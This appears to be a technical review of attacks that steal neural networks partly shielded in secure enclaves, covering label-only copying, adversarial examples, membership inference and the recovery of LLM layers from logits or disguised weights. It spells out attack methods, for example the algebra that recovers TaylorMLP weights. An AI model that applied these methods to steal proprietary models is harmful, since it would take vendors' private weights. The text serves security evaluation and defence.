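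Too few labels per class can't be the whole explanation, though. If Zhang and colleagues kept to their 1% limit on STL10, its copies also had only five labels per class, yet they reached 94.1% fidelity. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes to STL10's ten, which makes 4,950 pairs to tell apart instead of 45, and some pairs, such as maple and oak trees, are hard to distinguish. Five pictures of oaks might be enough for a copy to tell them from trucks but not from maples.

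The victim networks' predictions are also less confident on CIFAR-100. The unshielded networks were only 72.6% accurate, so many test images probably lie near a decision boundary, where a small error in the copied layer can change the label. AlexNet had both the lowest accuracy on this dataset and the lowest-fidelity copy.

Much of this damage does not show up in accuracy. Compared with the unshielded case, shielding the last layer lowered the copy's CIFAR-100 accuracy by 10 points but its fidelity by 23. When the copy disagrees with the victim, the copy is sometimes right.

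### Pictures designed to fool the victim

A thief can also use the copy to design adversarial examples, pictures altered slightly to fool the victim. Zhang and colleagues made them with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts every pixel a little in the direction that most increases the copy's error. They used seven steps and limited the total change to 3% of the brightness range.

Adversarial examples designed on the copies fooled the victims 99.7% of the time on average, compared with 15.4% for the fully shielded baseline. The lowest rate was 95.2%, for AlexNet on CIFAR-100, even though that copy disagreed with its victim on almost half of ordinary test images.

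The difference comes from the exposed layers. To work out how to change a picture, the attacker traces the copy's error back through every layer to the pixels, and all but one of those layers come from the victim. The replacement last layer only has to push the activations roughly away from the right class. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, where the attacker could read none of the victim's weights, a similar attack with 150,000 labels succeeded 70.8% of the time. Shielding the last layer therefore gives almost no protection against this kind of attack, even on CIFAR-100, where it reduces fidelity most.

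### How weak the fully shielded baseline is

Zhang and colleagues report that, in their main set of 12 cases, copies of networks protected by DarkneTZ were on average 3.92 times as accurate as the baseline copies, while unprotected networks were 4.28 times as accurate. Those ratios depend heavily on the baseline copies' accuracy. For VGG19 on CIFAR-10, the ratio is 8.3 because the baseline copy was only 10.9% accurate, and guessing would give 10%. For AlexNet on UTKFace, the ratio is 1.8, although the DarkneTZ copy was almost as accurate as the one for VGG19.

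The UTKFace baseline isn't really a successful attack either. Its copies were 45 to 49% accurate, which is about what a classifier would score by always predicting the largest of the four groups.

Attackers can do far better than the benchmark's baseline against a fully shielded network. Before making any queries, Shi and colleagues' copy had 80.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from generated pictures alone, whereas the baseline copies averaged 16.4%. Results for eNNclave also suggest that the public layers contain much more useful information than the baseline attacker extracted. Even the 34% loss of accuracy that Zhang and colleagues reported for it would leave victims that were about 83% accurate at 49 to 55%, although this comparison favours eNNclave because its last layers were trained on all the private data.

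The budget of only 500 queries weakens the baseline further, since a phone's owner could collect that many labels in minutes. More labels would narrow the 64-point gap in average fidelity, because the copy of a network with only its last layer shielded has much less room to improve than the copy of a fully shielded one. How fast the gap would narrow is unknown, because Zhang and colleagues tried larger budgets only against their own design and the fully shielded baseline.

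The benchmark's DarkneTZ copies are strong evidence that a few hundred labels are enough to closely replace a hidden last layer, but the benchmark provides much weaker evidence about how much safer the network would be if the enclave held all of it.

### Whether the copies really learned from labels

Zhang and colleagues state that the attacker sees only labels. The training code is a reason to check this, because Orekondy and colleagues used full probabilities in most of their Knockoff Nets experiments. The published code's README, reproduced on the *TEESlice-artifact* page of Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, names the script used to attack DarkneTZ but doesn't specify whether it trained on labels or probabilities.

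When no layers are shielded, an attacker can read every weight and has no need to train anything, as Zhang and colleagues note. Reusing the victim model should give 100% fidelity, yet they report between 93.4% and 99.95% in their table. The most likely explanation is that they trained these copies anyway. When they varied the amount of shielding, they reran the whole attack at each setting, and for some designs the unshielded case was the setting with zero shielding.

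Training on labels would then have made even a perfect copy differ from its victim, most of all where the victim is unsure. Fidelity was lowest on CIFAR-100, at 94.9%, which fits this explanation. Training on the victim's full probabilities would have changed a perfect copy very little.

This supports the claim that the copies learned from labels but doesn't settle it. Other parts of ordinary training, such as weight decay and random changes to the images, can also alter a copy that starts out perfect. Two results also fit the claim poorly. ShadowNet, another design in the benchmark, scrambles the exposed weights, and the attacker unscrambles them and then trains on the queried data. The AlexNet copies made this way reached exactly 100% fidelity on both CIFAR datasets, while the unshielded copies did not. If the DarkneTZ attack did use probabilities, its 87.6% average would come from a stronger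 attacker than the one Zhang and colleagues had in mind.

The tables contain some smaller errors too. For ResNet18 on UTKFace, Zhang and colleagues list the victim's accuracy as 87.0% and the unshielded copy's as 90.8%. Two networks whose accuracies differ by 3.8 points can agree on at most 96.2% of pictures, but the reported fidelity is 97.0%. The victim's figure probably comes from a different training run. In the table of adversarial examples, the column for Serdab, a design that shields the first layers, has exactly the same numbers as Serdab's fidelity column. The DarkneTZ column doesn't have this problem.

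### What hiding the scores adds

Every attack in the benchmark assumes the enclave returns only labels, so there are no matching copies trained on probabilities. The results show that labels are enough to make a close copy, but not how much closer a copy trained on probabilities would be.

The algebra for a linear head gives a rough upper estimate of fidelity. With 512 features, an attacker who kept the exposed layers unchanged would need 513 exact sets of probabilities to solve for the last layer. With 499 sets, just inside the CIFAR limit, they would know how the layer behaves in all but 14 of 513 dimensions, and fidelity would probably be close to 100%.

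On that assumption, hiding the scores could account for up to about 10 points of lost fidelity on CIFAR-10 and 28 on CIFAR-100. The effect may be smaller, because some of the loss probably comes from retraining layers the attacker already had right. The unshielded copies lost 5 points on CIFAR-100, apparently for this reason. A label-only attacker who kept the exposed layers fixed might avoid that loss. The estimate also applies only to this small budget, and more labels would narrow the difference.

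For STL10 and UTKFace, the query limits are too low to solve for the whole layer, even with exact scores. But the label-only copies agree with the models they copy on about 94 to 95% of pictures, so scores could raise agreement by at most 5 or 6 percentage points.

### How much of the network has to be shielded

One remedy is to put more layers in the enclave. Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack on DarkneTZ, shielding more of the network each time, starting from the output, until the copy was no better than one made from a fully shielded network. They measured the shielded part by its share of the network's arithmetic operations. A last layer with 512 inputs and 100 outputs needs 102,400 operations, well under 1% of the total for ResNet18.

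In the main set of 12 cases, the enclave had to do 82% of the computation on average, and all of it in eight cases. The table shows averages across all five networks for three measures of copying and one of membership inference.

| What the attacker must not do better than the baseline | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL10 | UTKFace | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the copy | 91% | 100% | 88% | 52% | 83% |
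| Fidelity of the copy | 86% | 100% | 88% | 52% | 82% |
| Success of adversarial examples | 91% | 99.9% | 95% | 88% | 93% |
| Membership inference | 19% | 29% | 14% | 22% | 21% |

On CIFAR-100, shielding only some of the layers, starting from the output, never lowered the copy's fidelity to the baseline. On UTKFace, shielding about half of the computation was enough on average, but the share needed ranged from 37% for the ResNets to 76% for VGG19. A developer can't easily guess the right share for a new network and would have to run the attack to find it.

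Shielding 82% of the computation removes most of the reason for shielding only part of a network. Zhang and colleagues put computation in an enclave at about 30 times slower than on a GPU. If the enclave does a share $s$ of the work, and moving data in and out is free, the slowdown compared with an unprotected network is

$$30s + (1-s) = 1 + 29s$$

For $s = 0.82$ this gives about 25, compared with 30 for the whole network. The developer would save only about a sixth of the time and still expose some trained layers.

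The weak baseline probably makes these requirements look stricter than they are in practice. When shielding must limit an attacker to an almost useless copy, even a few exposed layers can give the attacker a measurable advantage. With a larger query budget or a better attack, the baseline copy would be more accurate, so the target would be easier to meet and less shielding might be enough.

Shielding layers from the output backwards is still a reasonable choice if only part of the network can go inside the secure hardware. In the main set, working from the input forwards required shielding 95% of the computation to reach the baseline, and choosing middle layers at random required about the same. Shielding the largest weights required 91%, though on the two other networks it required less than working backwards from the output.

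Shielding the last layers has another advantage over shielding middle ones. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) note in *TBNet* that when shielded layers pass their outputs back to the exposed part of a network, an attacker can record the input-output pairs and train substitute layers on them. These outputs are full sets of activations, which give the attacker much more information than a label. A shielded block that runs to the end of the network never has to release them.

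### Why membership inference needs less shielding

Mo and colleagues designed DarkneTZ to protect the training data, and the benchmark supports their choice of layers for that purpose. In the main set, shielding about 17% of the computation, starting from the output, reduced membership inference to guessing, while starting from the input required shielding 68% of it.

Shielding only the last layer did not stop the attack, which correctly guessed whether a picture was in the training data 64% of the time on average, compared with 70% for an unprotected network and 50% for random guessing. On AlexNet trained on CIFAR-100, it was right 63% of the time. Mo and colleagues had reported 51.1% for the same kind of network and dataset, but their figure was precision rather than accuracy, and the attacks also differed. Zhang and colleagues' attacker first rebuilds the network from the exposed weights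 and a few labels, then looks for signs of memorised pictures in the copy's confidence scores, so hiding the original network's scores doesn't prevent the attack.

The victim networks in this test had thoroughly memorised their training data. They classified at least 99.9% of their training pictures correctly but only 48 to 93% of new ones, and this gap makes it easier to recognise pictures from the training set. A network that had overfitted less might need less shielding.

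Shielding the late layers hides most of what a membership attack uses, but an attacker copying the model needs the features that private training built throughout the network. If the last fifth of the computation is shielded, the attacker still has most of those features and can train the rest.

### Later tests of the same attack

*TEESlice*, the extended version of the benchmark, reports that copies were on average 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as the fully shielded baseline across the designs it tested, and unprotected networks were 4.57 times as accurate. These figures match the averages from pooling the first paper's 12 main cases with the eight in its appendix, so they appear to summarise the same experiments and shouldn't count as a replication.

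In *TensorShield*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar attack on victim models they had trained themselves. They also assumed label-only output and a query limit of 1% of the training data, and used the Knockoff Nets method. For a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, they put the four deepest layers, which held over 85% of the network's weights, in the enclave instead of just the last one. The attack still produced a copy clearly more accurate than the fully shielded baseline.

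That result is more consistent with the benchmark than it may seem. In a ResNet, late layers hold many more weights than early ones for a similar amount of computation, so shielding a late block can hide most of the weights but leave much of the computation exposed. The attacker gets the early and middle layers exactly as the victim's developers trained them and can use the public model as a starting point for the rest.

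Sun and colleagues found that hiding only about 8% of the weights could work as well as hiding everything, if the developer chose them from layers throughout the network. Their method scores each block of weights, called a tensor, by multiplying two quantities:

$$I_k = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}\,\Delta w_i\right)\bigl(1 - \cos(f_{\text{victim}}, f_{\text{public}})\bigr)$$

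The first is the average contribution of the tensor's $n$ weights to reducing the training loss $L$, where $\Delta w_i$ is the latest change to weight $w_i$. The second compares heat maps $f$, which show the parts of a picture that influence the victim and the public model at that point in the network. If the maps are alike, the attacker can get much the same tensor from the public model, so hiding the victim's version achieves little. In the ResNet18 example, the victim's first convolution responded to a picture much as the public model's did, so its score fell. A convolution in the third group of layers had changed a lot and kept a high score.

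The developer decides how many tensors to hide by simulating the theft and hiding more until the copy is within about one percentage point of the baseline. Sun and colleagues then evaluate the protection with the same type of attack. A thief who makes more queries, or who trains only the missing tensors, might do better than the simulated one. The 8% figure also comes from only one network and dataset. It is promising evidence that the choice of weights matters more than their number, but it doesn't show that hiding such a small part is enough against other attacks.

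The two sets of experiments give different estimates of how much partial shielding leaks. Sun and colleagues report that their method lowers copy accuracy by 28.5% on average compared with shielding only early or only late layers, nearly matching the fully shielded baseline. In Zhang and colleagues' data, average accuracy falls from 80.5% with only the last layer shielded to 23.8% with full shielding, a drop of 57 points, or 70%. The difference between the two results is large whether Sun and colleagues' 28.5% means percentage points or a relative drop.

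Several things could explain it. Sun and colleagues' comparison includes shielded blocks larger than a single layer, and their victim models were less accurate: their ResNet18 scored 60.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 79.9% for Zhang and colleagues'. Sun and colleagues' baseline attack may also have been stronger. They report only accuracy, so their results support the finding that shielding late layers fails to stop copying but can't be used to check the fidelity figures.

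The two groups largely agree on membership inference. Sun and colleagues found that hiding the final layer was often enough to protect simple networks, but in more complex ones the layers before it also revealed which pictures were in the training data.

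## Language models with only the last decoder layer shielded

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It reads text and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Meta's Llama 2 models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 320 times the number of classes in CIFAR-100.

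Most of the model is a stack of decoder layers. Each layer mixes information between tokens, a step called attention, and then processes each token's vector separately. Llama2-7B, with 7 billion weights, has 32 of these layers, and Llama2-70B has 80. After the last decoder layer, a linear layer called the output projection turns the final vector into logits.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Archilles’ Heel in Semi-open LLMs*, applied the DarkneTZ approach to language models by hiding only the last decoder layer. A revised version appeared at the EMNLP conference in 2025 as *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*. They considered a vendor whose model runs on a customer's own computers, where the customer can keep data private and fine-tune the exposed layers. Their copies of the model kept most of the original's test scores, but the experiments are weaker evidence about label-only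 output than they first seem.

### Labels and scores when the output is text

For a language model, the hard label is the token it emits. A soft output is either the full set of next-token probabilities or the final hidden vector, which anyone with the output projection can convert into those probabilities. Attackers can work with text alone. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes attackers who send selected prompts to a powerful model and train another model on its responses. *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation* (2025) presents an attack that uses the victim model's responses to decide which answers the copy should learn to prefer.

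How much a token reveals depends on how the software picks it. If it always takes the most likely token, the runners-up stay hidden, as they do with an image classifier's label. Chat systems often pick at random in proportion to the probabilities instead. Let $p_i$ be the victim's probability for token $i$, $q_i$ the copy's, and $y_i$ equal 1 for the emitted token and 0 for the rest. Over many random picks $y_i$ averages to $p_i$, so

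$$\mathbb{E}[\,q_i - y_i\,] = q_i - p_i$$

The left side is the average gradient from hard labels, and the right side is the gradient from full scores at a temperature of 1. Training on enough sampled text therefore moves the copy's probabilities towards the victim's, including the victim's confidence, which argmax labels can't reveal, however many are collected. Rare tokens are slow to learn this way, because estimating a probability of one in a thousand to within about 10% by counting takes around 100,000 samples from the same prompt.

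To return only tokens, an enclave must hold everything after the exposed layers, including the output projection and the step that picks the token. In Llama2-7B, the projection has 131 million weights, about two thirds as many as a decoder layer. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who can read every layer except the last decoder layer, and the hidden share they report for Llama2-70B, 1.25%, is one layer in 80. The projection therefore seems to sit outside the enclave. If so, the enclave must output the final hidden vector for every token, and the design leaks soft outputs whether or not the attacker trains on them.

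### How well the copies performed

The attacker fills the missing layer with random weights and trains on 51,000 examples. Half come from Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers, and half from the training questions that accompany MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The main attack trains every layer of the model. Huang and colleagues also tried two other attacks. One trains only the missing layer, and the other, SEM, trains a replacement to reproduce the vectors leaving the shielded block.

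They tested each copy on 16 benchmarks and divided each score by the original model's score on the same benchmark. They call the average of these ratios the average distillation ratio. The table gives the results of the main attack. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and BBH contains difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | Code | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH | Average, last layer shielded | Average, fully shielded |
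|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 58.6% | 79.6% | 96.7% | 93.3% | 77.9% | 22.8% |
| Llama2-7B | 90.9% | 78.6% | 110% | 101% | 86.5% | 25.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.2% | 31.1% | 81.7% | 63.3% | 73.7% | 22.8% |
| Phi-2 | 91.1% | 86.2% | 99.5% | 94.8% | 88.9% | 22.4% |

On Llama2-70B, training only the missing layer gave 78.1%, and the SEM attack gave 77.4%. If the first two attacks used text written by the original model, labels would seem from these figures to be as useful as hidden vectors for replacing a last decoder layer.

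### Whose answers the copies learned

The main text describes an attacker who gathers training data by querying the victim. In the appendix, however, Huang and colleagues describe taking examples from Alpaca and the MMLU training questions and putting them into fixed prompt formats, and they don't mention the victim writing any answers. Both datasets already contain answers, so the copies may have learned from those. The appendix also doesn't describe collecting the victim's token probabilities for the first two attacks.

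The MMLU scores also suggest that the copy learned from the datasets' own answers. Huang and colleagues repeated the attack on Llama2-7B, hiding a different single layer each time. When they hid layer 18, counting from zero, the copy correctly answered under 2% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, compared with 57% for the original. Yet it scored 48.2% on MMLU, where the original scored 45.8%. A copy this damaged probably scored higher on MMLU because it had learned from correct answers to similar questions, or at least learned the exam's format. This evidence is inconclusive, because the copy could also have learned the format from the original's answers.

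The figures of 77.9%, 78.1% and 77.4% therefore can't be used to compare hard labels with soft outputs. Even if the victim model did generate the answers, the SEM attack used a different loss, a higher learning rate and smaller batches, so the gap would partly reflect how well each attack was tuned.

If the answers came from the datasets, the result is worse for the vendor than a successful label-only attack, because the attacker would have replaced the hidden layer using public data and no queries. Restricting the enclave's output could not have stopped them. The image benchmark by Zhang and colleagues does not rule out this possibility either, since it did not include a copy trained on correct labels from another source.

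The training text contains too little information for the copies to have recovered the layer's exact weights. A decoder layer in Llama2-7B has about 200 million weights, and a token carries at most 15 bits, so determining each weight to 16 bits would take at least 213 million tokens. The 51,000 training examples, cut off at 512 tokens each, contain at most 26 million tokens.

### What happened with more data

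Huang and colleagues also enlarged the training set for Llama2-7B. With the last layer hidden, the ratio rose from 86.5% at 51,000 examples to 89.1% at 100,000, 91.3% at 200,000, 94.5% at 300,000 and 96.9% at 500,000.

Only the first increase, to 100,000 examples, isolates the effect of size, because it keeps the same two sources in the same proportions. The larger sets add medical and programming conversations generated with ChatGPT, then more mathematics problems, then 180,000 examples from OpenOrca, whose answers come from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Some of the later improvement may have come from the new subjects, or from training on answers from better models than Llama 2. The trend is good evidence that an attacker with varied data can restore most of a model's test performance, but it doesn't show how many of the victim's own answers the attacker would need.

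### What the ratio leaves out

The distillation ratio compares the two models' overall test scores, so it measures relative accuracy rather than fidelity. Llama2-70B scored 63.1% on MMLU, and a ratio of 96.7% puts its copy at about 61.0%. Two models with those scores could agree on anywhere from 24% to 98% of the questions. *A Middle Path* says in its abstract that the attack can produce a functionally equivalent replica, but a ratio of test scores cannot establish functional equivalence.

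The Llama2-7B copy's ratio of 110% on MMLU illustrates the problem. The copy answered more questions correctly than the original, so it must have disagreed with the original on some of them. Those disagreements would lower its fidelity, but they raise its ratio.

The training data also overlap with the tests in the type of question, though not in the test questions themselves. According to the dataset card for the Center for AI Safety's *MMLU*, the auxiliary training questions come from ARC, OpenBookQA, RACE and other question sets. Huang and colleagues test on ARC and OpenBookQA as well as MMLU, but the overlap for those first two is probably small. The file list for ncoop57's *mmmlu* on Hugging Face shows 154 MB of RACE questions but less than 1.5 MB from ARC and OpenBookQA together. Practice on multiple-choice questions in general could still raise the scores.

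Low ratios also need careful interpretation, because guessing raises scores on multiple-choice tests. When the enclave held all of Llama2-70B, the copy learned almost nothing but still had a ratio of 22.8%. It scored 50.8% on PIQA, which offers two choices, and 26.7% on HellaSwag, which offers four. On tasks that required writing an answer, it scored zero or close to it. The original scored 80.7% on PIQA, so guessing alone gives the copy a ratio of about 62% on that test.

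A fairer scale would therefore start at the fully shielded copy's score:

$$\frac{77.9 - 22.8}{100 - 22.8} \approx 71\%$$

By the same calculation, the Llama2-7B copy recovered 82% of the available performance, the Mistral copy 66% and the Phi-2 copy 86%. These percentages are still high, but an average can hide the loss of a whole skill. When Huang and colleagues hid Mistral's second-to-last layer instead of its last, the copy solved only 0.25% of the GSM8K problems, while the original solved 38.2%. The copy's average score was still 64% of the original's.

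The fully shielded baseline is also far too weak. The attacker knows the architecture but starts from random weights, and 51,000 examples can't replace the trillions of tokens used to train such a model. A real attacker would start from one of the many capable open models and fine-tune it on the victim's replies. The image benchmark's baseline was weak too, but it at least started from public weights.

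### Why a missing last layer does little damage

A decoder layer doesn't compute a new vector from scratch. It adds a correction to the one it receives:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)$$

If an attacker replaces the last layer's weights with random ones, $F_l$ becomes noise, but $x_l$ still passes through with the result of every earlier layer. An image classifier with a random last layer, by contrast, performs no better than chance.

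To measure the damage before any training, Huang and colleagues filled the hidden layer with random weights and recorded the copy's average loss, which they call distillation difficulty. Their figures fit this account. The table compares distillation difficulty with the ratio after training, for Llama2-7B with one layer hidden. These ratios divide the copy's average score by the original's, so they are a little higher than those in the main results.

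| Hidden layer (numbered 0 to 31) | Loss before training | Ratio after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1 | 30.8% |
| 14 | 11.1 | 31.9% |
| 18 | 9.5 | 43.9% |
| 22 | 7.1 | 63.5% |
| 26 | 4.7 | 75.4% |
| 30 | 3.1 | 86.2% |
| All layers | 11.2 | 31.4% |

Guessing evenly among 32,000 tokens gives a loss of $\ln 32{,}000$, or about 10.4. The model did slightly worse than that with an early layer replaced, but with layer 30 replaced its loss was only 3.1, equivalent to choosing among about 21 equally likely tokens. The copy therefore has much of its performance before the attacker learns anything about the hidden layer.

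A useful control would be to delete the shielded layer, train the remaining layers on the same data and compare the results. Without this control, we cannot tell how much of the 86.5% came from rebuilding the shielded layer and how much came from adapting the rest of the model to its absence.

### Shielding the first layers instead

The table also shows why Huang and colleagues recommend hiding early layers. Their design, SOLID, hides the first two decoder layers of Llama2-70B, or 2.5% of the weights, and the copy's ratio was 21.9%, slightly below the 22.8% for a fully shielded model. In a separate comparison, hiding the first two layers gave 21.7% and hiding the last two gave 74.9%. The choice made almost no difference to customers, as the two versions scored 62.4% and 62.5% after fine-tuning on mathematics.

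How much of the first layer a vendor has to hide depends on the model. With about 160 million of the weights in Llama2-7B's first layer hidden, the copy reached 54.7%, but hiding the full layer of about 200 million cut that to 29.5%. In Mistral-7B, hiding about 100 million weights, less than one layer, limited the copy to 26.1%, about the same as hiding the whole model. Increasing the attacker's training data from 51,000 to 500,000 examples raised the ratio under SOLID only from 25.3% to 25.8%.

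The attacks failed completely, but this doesn't show that the layers are safe. An early shielded block has to pass its output vectors to the exposed layers, where the attacker can record them. In Llama2-7B each vector has 4,096 numbers, so a 512-token text yields about 2.1 million. A hundred such texts supply roughly as many numbers as the shielded layer has weights. An attacker who can also read the token vectors going in has both the inputs and outputs of a single layer, which is much more information than a label.

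Huang and colleagues tried this attack. SEM trained a replacement on the recorded vectors for 30 passes through the data, and the copies still did no better than guessing, at 25.0% for Llama2-7B and 22.4% for Llama2-70B. With that much information, the obstacle was probably the training rather than a lack of data. They used only one loss function and one set of training settings, so a better attack might succeed. The result is strong evidence that ordinary fine-tuning fails, but weaker evidence that an attacker who specialises in rebuilding one layer would fail too.

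### The transition-layer theorem

Huang and colleagues support the design with a theorem about a simplified model. Let each row of $X$ be one token's vector. Every layer then computes

$$\varphi(X) = X + A(X)\,X$$

where $A(X)$ is the attention matrix, whose rows each sum to 1. Real decoder layers also have an MLP, a small network applied to each token, and attention normally transforms the vectors it mixes. The theorem leaves out both. It also assumes bounded weights and an infinitely deep model in which one hidden layer, a fraction $\alpha$ of the way up, is the only one the attacker got wrong.

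The proof splits $X$ into what all the tokens share and how they differ. Averaging identical vectors changes nothing, so each layer doubles the shared part. It multiplies the differences by at most $1+\beta$, where $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the bound on the weights. After $L$ layers, the differences have shrunk relative to the shared part by a factor of at least

$$\left(\frac{2}{1+\beta}\right)^{L}$$

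With $\beta = 0.5$ and 32 layers, that is a factor of about 10,000. In the limit every token has the same vector, and the model can't tell one token from another. The theorem gives a threshold:

$$\alpha^* = \log_2\frac{2}{1+\beta}$$

Almost any error the attacker could make in a layer below this fraction of the depth causes the copy's output to collapse, but when the error is in a layer above it, the output doesn't collapse for at least some weights and inputs. Huang and colleagues conclude that errors in early layers ruin a copy and errors in late layers have a limited effect.

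That conclusion doesn't follow, because the argument doesn't depend on the hidden layer being wrong. Every layer in the model, including the original hidden layer, doubles the shared part and damps the differences. By the same lemmas, the victim's output also collapses on nearly every input, to the same vector as the copy's, so even a perfect copy would count as a failure. The proof also assumes that the directions an attention matrix stretches are at right angles to each other, which is true of symmetric matrices but not of attention matrices in general.

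The formula also doesn't predict where the transition falls in a real model, since Huang and colleagues don't measure $\beta$. In their experiments, the copies began to recover after about layer 14 of Llama2-7B and layer 24 of Mistral-7B. In Phi-2, another 32-layer model, hiding only the first pair of layers defeated the attack, but hiding the next pair instead let the copy reach 56%. The case for shielding early layers depends on these measurements.

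SOLID uses a score called distillation difficulty to avoid running a full attack for every possible choice of hidden layers. The score is the model's loss when the hidden layers have random weights, and the vendor looks for the smallest set of layers that scores about as high as hiding the whole model. In Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-2 and Phi-1.5, the correlation between this score and the average ratio after training was between −0.92 and −0.98, so a high initial loss reliably meant a poor copy.

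The score failed on OPT-350M, a 24-layer model with 350 million weights, where the correlation was −0.33. Hiding middle layers protected that model best, so the method, which hides layers from the bottom up, could not find the smallest safe set. Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's size, but the cause is uncertain because OPT-350M also comes from a different family and they tested no other model that small. A vendor would need to run real attacks on a new model before relying on the score.

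### When full scores didn't help

In *Taylor Unswift*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2024) tested an attack that used much richer outputs, and it failed badly. The paper proposes TaylorMLP, which needs no enclave. The vendor publishes some of the weights in a disguised form that gives the right answers but runs several times more slowly. To test this protection, Wang and colleagues replaced the protected weights in Llama-3-8B with random ones and trained the copy to match the original's next-token distributions. The unprotected weights kept their original values.

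Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. The original model's perplexity was 12.72. The copy's was 256.62 in the paper's results table but 265.62 in its text, so two digits were probably swapped in one of them. On one prompt, the copy just repeated the same meaningless word.

The failure doesn't mean that distributions teach a copy less than text does. The two experiments differ in almost everything else:

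| | Last-layer attack on Llama2-7B | TaylorMLP distillation test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing weights | About 200 million, in one layer | 1.31 billion, across all 32 layers |
| Training examples | 51,000 | 35,600 |
| Passes through the data | 5 | 1 |
| Training target | Answers of uncertain origin | The original's token distributions |

Wang and colleagues damaged both the early and late layers, and SOLID's results show that damage to early layers is hard to repair. They also stopped training after a single pass, or about 560 updates at the batch size they list, compared with about 2,000 for Llama2-7B. They didn't test hard labels, so the experiment can't show how much the distributions helped.

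Another of their tests suggests that the simulated attacker was weak. After they fine-tuned a damaged Mistral-7B on labelled questions, it scored 12% on MMLU, about half the 25% expected from guessing or always choosing the same answer.

A different attack later broke the scheme completely. TaylorMLP publishes the coefficients of a Taylor series, which approximates a function by adding up powers of its input. For one row $W$ of the protected weights, the coefficients of order $n \ge 1$ are

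$$\Theta_n = W \odot \frac{\mathrm{Act}^{(n)}(x)}{n!}$$

Here $\mathrm{Act}^{(n)}$ is the $n$th derivative of the layer's activation function, $x$ is a hidden vector and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, noticed that dividing the coefficients of one order by those of another cancels the weights:

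$$\frac{m!\,\Theta_m}{n!\,\Theta_n} = \frac{\mathrm{Act}^{(m)}(x)}{\mathrm{Act}^{(n)}(x)}$$

The activation function is public, so the attacker can solve for each entry of $x$ and then divide it out to get $W$. Yang and colleagues recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the protected weights in six OPT and Llama 2 models, counting a weight as recovered if the error was under 1%. Attacking the largest model, which has 13 billion weights, took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor and cost about 22 cents. The attack did not use the model's outputs, so the failed distillation test did not reveal this weakness.

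Attacks have also succeeded against systems that combine an enclave with disguised weights outside it. *Game of Arrows* (USENIX Security 2025) describes an attack that recovered private weights with over 98% accuracy from five lightweight schemes that disguise language models' weights.

### What logits reveal about the output projection

If an enclave holds the output projection and returns full logits, an attacker can learn much of that layer by algebra. Huang and colleagues credit Carlini and colleagues (2024) with extracting the entire projection layer of a language model, and the size of its hidden vectors, through queries. Let $W$ be the projection, with one row for each of $V$ tokens and one column for each of the $d$ numbers in a hidden vector. The attacker collects the logits from $n$ different positions in the text and puts them side by side:

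$$Z = WH$$

The columns of $H$ are the hidden vectors, which a remote attacker can't see. Each column of $Z$ has $V$ entries, but all the columns lie in a $d$-dimensional space because $W$ produced each one from $d$ numbers. For Llama2-7B, $V$ is 32,000 and $d$ is 4,096. Once the attacker has more than $d$ sufficiently varied columns of $Z$, they can find $d$ with a standard factorisation called singular value decomposition.

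The same factorisation gives the projection up to an unknown change of coordinates. For any invertible $d \times d$ matrix $G$,

$$WH = (WG)(G^{-1}H)$$

so the logits alone can't tell $W$ from $WG$. A thief who trains new layers in front of the recovered projection can let them absorb the difference. If the projection is the only hidden layer, the attacker can read $H$ directly and the ambiguity disappears, as it did for the linear head. A hidden decoder layer in front of the projection keeps $H$ out of reach, and the logits then yield only the shared space.

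An enclave that outputs only tokens blocks this calculation, because the attacker gets no matrix of logits to factorise. An enclave that releases only the top few logits may still be vulnerable. *Clone What You Can't Steal* describes an attack that rebuilds the projection from these logits with fewer than 10,000 queries, then trains a small copy of the remaining layers on public text.

Its 6-layer copy of a 6-layer model matched 97.6% of the geometry of the original's hidden vectors and had 7.31% higher perplexity. Neither figure measures how often the two models would choose the same token. The paper also gives an average loss of 7.58. If that is the usual loss per token, the perplexity would be nearly 2,000, far worse than even the failed copy in the TaylorMLP test, though the two tests used different models and possibly different text. The original must then have been almost as poor, so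 matching it closely is weak evidence that the method would work on a capable model.

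## Designs that keep private training out of the exposed layers

If a copy's fidelity comes mostly from the privately trained weights that DarkneTZ exposes, copies should be much worse when the exposed weights contain nothing private. Zhang and colleagues built TEESlice to keep private training out of the exposed weights, and ran the same label-only attack on it as on DarkneTZ.

### How TEESlice divides a network

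The developer starts with a public pre-trained network, a ResNet18 in the experiments. This backbone runs on the GPU with its weights unchanged. The developer then adds small private layers, called slices, which run in the enclave. Each slice takes the output of one backbone layer and passes its result to a later one. The developer trains only the slices on private data, and each slice is 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it feeds.

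The developer begins training with a slice for every pair of backbone layers less than three apart. Each slice's output is scaled by a number learned during training. The developer removes the slices with the smallest numbers, retrains the rest, and repeats. Pruning is supposed to continue only while the network keeps at least 99% of the accuracy of one trained in the ordinary way.

Because the slices pass results back to the backbone, the activations outside the enclave depend on private weights even though the weights around them are public. TEESlice therefore encrypts these activations, to stop an attacker from training replacements on a slice's recorded inputs and outputs. The enclave rounds the activations $h$ to 8-bit whole numbers, adds a random mask $r$, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime $p$:

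$$h_e = (h + r) \bmod p$$

The GPU applies a linear layer $g$ to the masked numbers. The enclave then subtracts the layer's response to the mask alone:

$$g(h) \equiv g(h_e) - g(r) \pmod p$$

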